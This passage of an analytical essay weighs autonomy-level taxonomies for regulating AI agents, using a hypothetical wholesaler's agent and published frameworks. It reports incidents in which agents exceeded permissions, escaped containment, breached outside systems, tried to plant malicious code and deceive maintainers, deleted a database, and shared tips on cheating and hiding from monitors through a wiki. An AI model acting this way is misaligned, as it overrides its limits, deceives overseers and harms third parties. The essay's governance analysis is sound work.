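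Anthropic concludes that governments shouldn't require approval for every action. It sells the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the evidence on automation bias also gives reasons to doubt that constant approval works. The interruption figures don't show that watching works better, because they count how often users stepped in but not the mistakes users missed.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The agent took about 10 actions for each instruction. A single autonomy level would have to combine the user's control over the plan with the agent's control over the details, even though a mistake in either could cause harm.

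The sample excludes sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. A test of high autonomy would need those sessions most. The study also measures success from transcripts and doesn't track what happened to the code afterwards.

Within Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Less intervention can coincide with better results, but the product also changed during those months, so this isn't evidence that intervening less caused the improvement.

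### The argument that risk rises with autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* makes the strongest case for treating autonomy as a measure of danger. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, product marketing and news coverage, and considered how greater autonomy would affect 14 values, including privacy, safety and accuracy. They concluded that it increases the risks to nine of them and brings both risks and benefits for the other five, which include efficiency and equity.

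The argument linking autonomy levels to harm is based on how developers control agents and doesn't use incident rates. When developers choose which functions an agent can run, they can block dangerous ones, such as sending data to outsiders. If the agent can write and run new code, it may find a way around those blocks that the developers didn't foresee. Steps that are safe separately can also combine into something harmful, and an early error can affect every later step.

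Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, but people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. Human control prevented a disaster because people had other evidence and enough time to look at it. At PocketOS, an approval request might have helped, but someone watching the agent work would have had only nine seconds to react.

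Evidence from Wang and colleagues supports part of this argument. Agents that act without waiting for a person can do damage before anyone can stop them, and some of that damage is permanent. Removing a useful check probably makes a given task riskier if the agent's permissions and everything else stay the same.

Even if autonomy makes each task riskier, more autonomous agents may cause harm less often, because people choose which tasks to hand over. Suppose that removing human approval doubles the chance of harm, from 1% to 2% when an agent tidies files and from 10% to 20% when it edits hospital records. If people require approval only for editing hospital records, the supervised agents will cause harm 10% of the time and the unsupervised ones 2%. A regulator who inspected the most autonomous agents first would then start with those less likely to cause harm.

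The top level on Mitchell and colleagues' scale is also too broad to pick out the dangerous agents. It includes systems that write and run new code, which coding agents now do routinely. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's February study. If coding agents at the top level made half of all tool calls, that level's rate of harmful events per call couldn't exceed twice the overall average, even if agents at that level caused every harmful event.

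Mitchell and colleagues could answer that they mean agents whose code can go "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent confined to a sealed test environment. This class is more useful, but placing an agent in it requires knowing what the agent can access as well as how independently it works.

### A better test

Public incident reports rarely include which tools an agent could use. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing reporting systems don't collect enough information to explain agents' failures, and gives users' prompts as an example of what would help. In the Agent Incident Registry, the field for which tools the agent could use is "unknown" in all 487 records. Researchers therefore can't compare agents that had the same access but different levels of autonomy.

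Wang and colleagues suggest testing the same model on the same task while changing how people supervise it. For example, a company could randomly assign coding sessions to run with or without approval, in copies of real systems where a deletion would hurt nobody, and count the destructive actions in each group.

The trial would have to be large if such actions are rare. Suppose an agent does something destructive in one of every 10,000 sessions with approval and two of every 10,000 without. The trial would need about 235,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is 470,000 sessions in total, not many more than Anthropic analysed for its June study.

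## Does a fixed class still fit a general-purpose agent?

A trial of coding sessions with and without approval would hold each agent at one level of autonomy throughout, but in ordinary use a general-purpose agent's autonomy varies. The same agent can answer a question and later change a company's records, which puts it in a different class under most functional taxonomies.

### One agent, one day

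Suppose a furniture wholesaler gives its office manager an agent that can draft emails and can read and edit the customer database. At nine the manager asks which customers will probably pay late this month, and the agent lists six. At noon it drafts a reminder to one of them, and the manager rewrites part of it before sending it. At five the manager asks it to merge duplicate customer records, then goes home. The agent decides which records are duplicates and deletes the extras from the live database.

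| Task | Output type | Who takes the final step | Feng and colleagues' level | CSET's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payers | Prediction | Manager | 1 | 3 (least autonomous) |
| Reminder email | Content | Manager | 2, arguably 1 | 3 |
| Duplicate records | Decisions | Agent | 5 | 1 (most autonomous) |

The model and its permissions stay the same all day, and only the requests change. SAE International's driving levels can handle a milder version of this problem, since one car can have features at several levels. A carmaker knows which features it has built and can rate each one before selling the car, but nobody can list everything the manager might ask for.

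A regulator who wants to give the agent one label has to decide which task the label should describe. If the regulator uses the most common task, the agent would probably be classed as advisory, because managers ask questions more often than they order deletions. That label would not reflect the task most likely to destroy something. Using the most independent task the agent can do avoids this problem, but it puts nearly every agent with a useful tool in the top class. Membership in that class would then predict little about which agents cause harm.

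### What the developer can't know in advance

A developer doesn't know what customers will do with a general-purpose agent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) warns that such agents may behave unexpectedly in settings nobody anticipated and carry risks from one field to another. Users may not know what to expect either. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which people were unsure how much an agent would do in response to a prompt, so some hesitated to write one.

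Even the label "agent" may fit the system for only part of the day. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", a definition Lassiter and Bent quote. The evening's work fits this better than the morning's question does. Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and use of tools, so answering the morning's question might count if the system chose which records to search.

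The developer doesn't control what the agent can access, either. If the wholesaler withdrew the right to delete records, the five o'clock task would become advice about which records to merge. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the profile of a single underlying model can "vary hugely" with its tools and surroundings. So a class the developer assigns before sale depends on settings the customer chooses later.

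### Agents that work together

Several agents can also do things together that none of them does alone. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data at ExxonMobil, the oil company where the researchers work. A supervising agent assigns work to specialists. One finds the gap, another works out the cause and a third starts the repair. On the paper's five-level capability scale, each specialist is at level 3, but the whole system is at level 4 because the agents together can plan the steps from a goal to a finished repair.

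*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* gives a group of agents the same risk tier as its highest-risk member. This accounts for a dangerous member but can miss a danger that comes from combining the agents. The EU's draft guidelines also assess linked agents as one system, but based on that system's purpose.

All of these approaches assume that somebody knows which agents belong together. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents spent about two months using a largely dormant German-language programming wiki as a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits and shared tips on cheating and on hiding their behaviour from human monitors. Rating each agent separately would have missed this, and rating them as a group would have required someone to notice the group first.

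### Autonomy granted and autonomy exercised

An autonomy level usually describes what people intend to let a system do. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents had done more than people intended to allow.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counts 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page by mid-October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. During a test, another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet the testers hadn't given it. In both cases, the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was acceptable. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026)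 describes more serious cases, in which agents got into the systems of companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Part of OpenAI's explanation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), is that it had sometimes rewarded models in training after they used unintended methods, which may have taught them to do so again. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access during training and testing and extended its monitoring.

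Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic later examined one model's training but couldn't identify a single cause of its biased reasoning. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) discloses further, less severe cases, some on US government websites, and describes their real-world impact as "minimal".

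AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the people running it, but a maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

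AISI's explanation is that the agents persisted with a difficult task and that nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. Some task instructions also wrongly implied that the task had no solution within bounds. Those instructions can't be the whole cause, because agents with correct instructions sometimes did the same.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic's had a connection that nobody intended, and AISI's had one that the testers gave them deliberately. Martin thinks the common failure was a lack of monitoring. AISI's agents had the technical permissions that the testers planned, but they still went beyond their task. Recording an agent's permissions is therefore not enough to establish how much autonomy it will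 exercise.

### Same permissions, different models

AISI's report includes the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, which most incident records lack. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models took no such action in a combined 44 runs. All seven worked on similar challenges with internet access, so a functional taxonomy would put them in the same class and couldn't explain why their rates ranged from zero to 21%.

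The real difference between the models may be smaller, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and messages online that later agents found and used.

Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests for biased reasoning and recklessness. As with clinical studies of medical devices, testing how a system behaves might predict trouble better than knowing its class. The evidence is weak here too, because these tests measure behaviours that Anthropic had already seen in the incidents. The company acknowledges that it is hard to build tests that predict how a model will behave in the real world.

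The disclosures also don't show how often agents exceed their permissions in ordinary use. AISI's set-up isn't available to the public, and companies choose what to report. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI didn't disclose the wiki activity at first because it resembled earlier cases, and later said it needed standards for sharing such incidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades each known case by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The grades help compare events, but nobody can assign them before an incident happens.

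### Rating each deployment or each action

One fix is to classify each deployment rather than each product. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when one agent becomes a different agent, and suggest regularly reappraising agents in the settings where people use them. This would capture the wholesaler's choice of permissions, but it wouldn't separate the day's three tasks, which all happen in one deployment.

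Separating an agent's actions means rating each one, most obviously by the permission it needs and whether anyone can undo it. Listing late payers needs only permission to read records. A draft email affects nobody until someone sends it. Merging records needs permission to delete and may be permanent. These criteria suit agents well because software could check them before each action.

Permissions are settings that an inspector can in principle look up, although Cihon and colleagues' coders agreed poorly on which actions an agent could take. Reversibility is harder to judge. Zheng and colleagues count a change to stored code as reversible and a command to a chemical plant as irreversible. They also call their own data repairs reversible, but warn that an unsupervised repair could silently introduce errors.

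Both descriptions can be true, because people can only undo a mistake they have noticed. If the wholesaler keeps backups for 30 days and discovers after six weeks that two customers were wrongly merged, it can no longer reverse the deletion. A rating of the action would have to include how quickly someone is likely to find an error.

I know of no study that has rated agents' actions this way and then compared the ratings with later harm. Such a study would need records of what each agent could do at the time. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers retain information for incident investigators, which would supply some of these records, but researchers would also need logs from the many cases where nothing went wrong.

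### Separating capability from permission

Zheng and colleagues rate what an agent can do separately from what its owner lets it do.

| Level | Capability | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns or does simple reasoning when called | Does single tasks on command |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise | Advises only |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a set task | Acts under supervision, with approval, a way to undo the action or other mitigation |
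| 4 | Turns an open-ended goal into a plan and carries it out | Pursues a goal without approval for each step |
| 5 | Runs an operation and adapts to changes | Runs it within policies that people set beforehand |

Reviewers first rate the system's capability, which determines the highest permission level it can have. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable and choose a permission level no higher than that maximum. If the risk is too high even at level 1, the developers have to redesign the system.

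The paper describes two ExxonMobil systems whose permission levels are set one below their capability levels. The data-repair system has capability level 4 and permission level 3, so a person approves consequential repairs. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It could act at level 3 but only advises, because nobody can independently verify its answers and a wrongly sized piece of equipment is hard to replace once it is down a well.

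This scheme handles changing permissions better than a single autonomy scale does. If ExxonMobil made the data-repair system advisory, the system's permission would fall to level 2 and its capability rating would stay the same. The wholesaler's agent could keep one capability rating all day while its permission varied by task.

The evidence for the scheme is thin. Zheng and colleagues say the two deployments show that it manages risk effectively, but they report no harm rates and no comparison with the same systems at a higher permission level. The deployments show only that a large company can use the scheme. Zheng and colleagues also leave measuring how much people's ratings vary to future work, although consistency is one of the scheme's design aims.

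Later comparisons of harm rates between permission levels could also mislead, because reviewers who judge risk well will give the most dangerous work the lowest permissions.

### Four scores for each agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose a profile with four scores from 0 to 5. Autonomy is how far an agent can act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much it can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. Goal complexity covers how hard its goals are to plan for, and generality is the range of tasks it can do. They rate four systems:

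| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, with no tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy score, but AlphaGo can affect only a game of Go. The efficacy score captures that difference, but it describes how much harm a system could do more than how much it does. Waymo's car has the highest efficacy score of the four because it moves through real traffic, yet it has far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

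The efficacy score is also hard to assign when an agent deletes live records from the wholesaler's database. The score depends on whether the agent works in a simulated environment, one where people carry out its suggestions, or a physical one. The deletion has real effects, needs no human intermediary and moves nothing physical, so it doesn't fit any of these well. If its impact is "intermediate", the score is 2, 3 or 4 depending on which environment a reviewer picks, so careful reviewers could disagree by two levels.

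Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call these judgements heuristics and say that consistent measurement needs further work. They don't test the profiles against harm. Testing whole profiles would be difficult because four scores with six values each allow 1,296 combinations, while the Agent Incident Registry has 487 records. Researchers would have to test the scores one at a time or merge many profiles.

### Twelve scores and three tiers

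*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses more factors but combines them into a single tier. Reviewers score an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions. An agent is in Tier 3, the highest, if any score is 3 or if the agent is at Feng and colleagues' level 5. It is in Tier 1 only if every score is 1. All other agents are in Tier 2.

The table applies the scheme to each of the wholesaler's tasks, on the assumption that the agent remembers only the current session, the customer data is confidential but not legally regulated, and a backup would restore most of the deleted records.

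| Dimension | Late payers | Reminder email | Duplicate records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Scope of decisions | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Errors can build up over time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Authority to act | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reach into other systems | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of people affected | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Memory | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Difficulty of undoing the action | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Control over other agents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
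| Sensitivity of data | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Harm from combining data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ways for data to leave | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Tier | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The tiers match common sense here, but small changes to the example have odd effects:

- If the manager approved every merge first, the autonomy score would fall to 1 and the task would drop to Tier 2.
- If the wholesaler instead made every deletion easy to undo, the task would stay in Tier 3, because its autonomy score would still be 3. Railway's 48-hour delay would earn no credit for the same reason.
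- If the database held legally regulated data, all three tasks would be in Tier 3, and the scheme would no longer distinguish a question from a deletion.

The framework's highest-score rule is meant to stop any number of low-risk properties from offsetting a high-risk one. That makes sense when choosing safeguards, because an average could hide a single fatal weakness. But the rule makes the top tier very large. If each agent had a 10% chance of scoring 3 on each dimension, independently of the others, 72% of agents would be in Tier 3 and the tier's lift couldn't exceed 1.4. The framework's own examples put four of the seven agent types in Tier 3 and none in Tier 1.

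The same rule magnifies disagreement. Suppose an agent deserves no 3s, and a reviewer mistakenly gives one 5% of the time on each dimension. The reviewer would put the agent in Tier 3 46% of the time. (Real scores and real mistakes are probably correlated, which would lower both the 72% and the 46%.)

The published examples suggest that such mistakes are easy to make. Under the framework, a tool that only suggests code should fall in Tier 1, but the worked example puts one in Tier 2. The framework also gives agents that execute purchases and payments a 1 for authority to act, although its rubric defines 1 as "read-only or advisory" and gives "full transaction execution authority" a 3. With a 3, those agents would move from Tier 2 to Tier 3. As published, they rank below decision-support systems, which only advise but may handle regulated data.

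*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* acknowledges that scoring is subjective and that a score describes an agent only at the time of assessment. It tells users to repeat the assessment whenever an agent's abilities, tools or setting change. It reports no measure of agreement between reviewers and no comparison of its tiers with later incidents.

### Levels as limits

Someone who favours simple levels could reply that these repairs address the wrong problem. "This agent may only advise" could be a useful rule for a deployer to enforce even if it is a poor description of everything the agent does, just as a speed limit is worth having even though it is a poor estimate of how fast traffic is moving.

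Reviewers need to agree on much less when a level is used this way. They only have to decide whether an agent's account can delete records, not whether its autonomy is "medium" or "high". A deployer can also check compliance by counting the times an agent tried to exceed its limit, long before there are enough injuries or lost databases to compare harm rates.

The limit has to be part of the system, because an instruction alone didn't stop Replit's agent from deleting a database. AISI concluded from its own tests that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to probe it. It is adding narrower controls on internet access, along with monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test. The wholesaler could give its agent an account that can read records and propose merges but can't delete anything. The manager would approve the merges the next morning, and backups would protect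 against mistaken approvals.

A limit that is too tight wastes much of what the agent can do, and the company has a reason to loosen it whenever approvals slow the work down. So someone still has to predict which tasks are dangerous enough to need a tight limit. Zheng and colleagues judged each task by whether anyone could verify the agent's answers and undo its actions.
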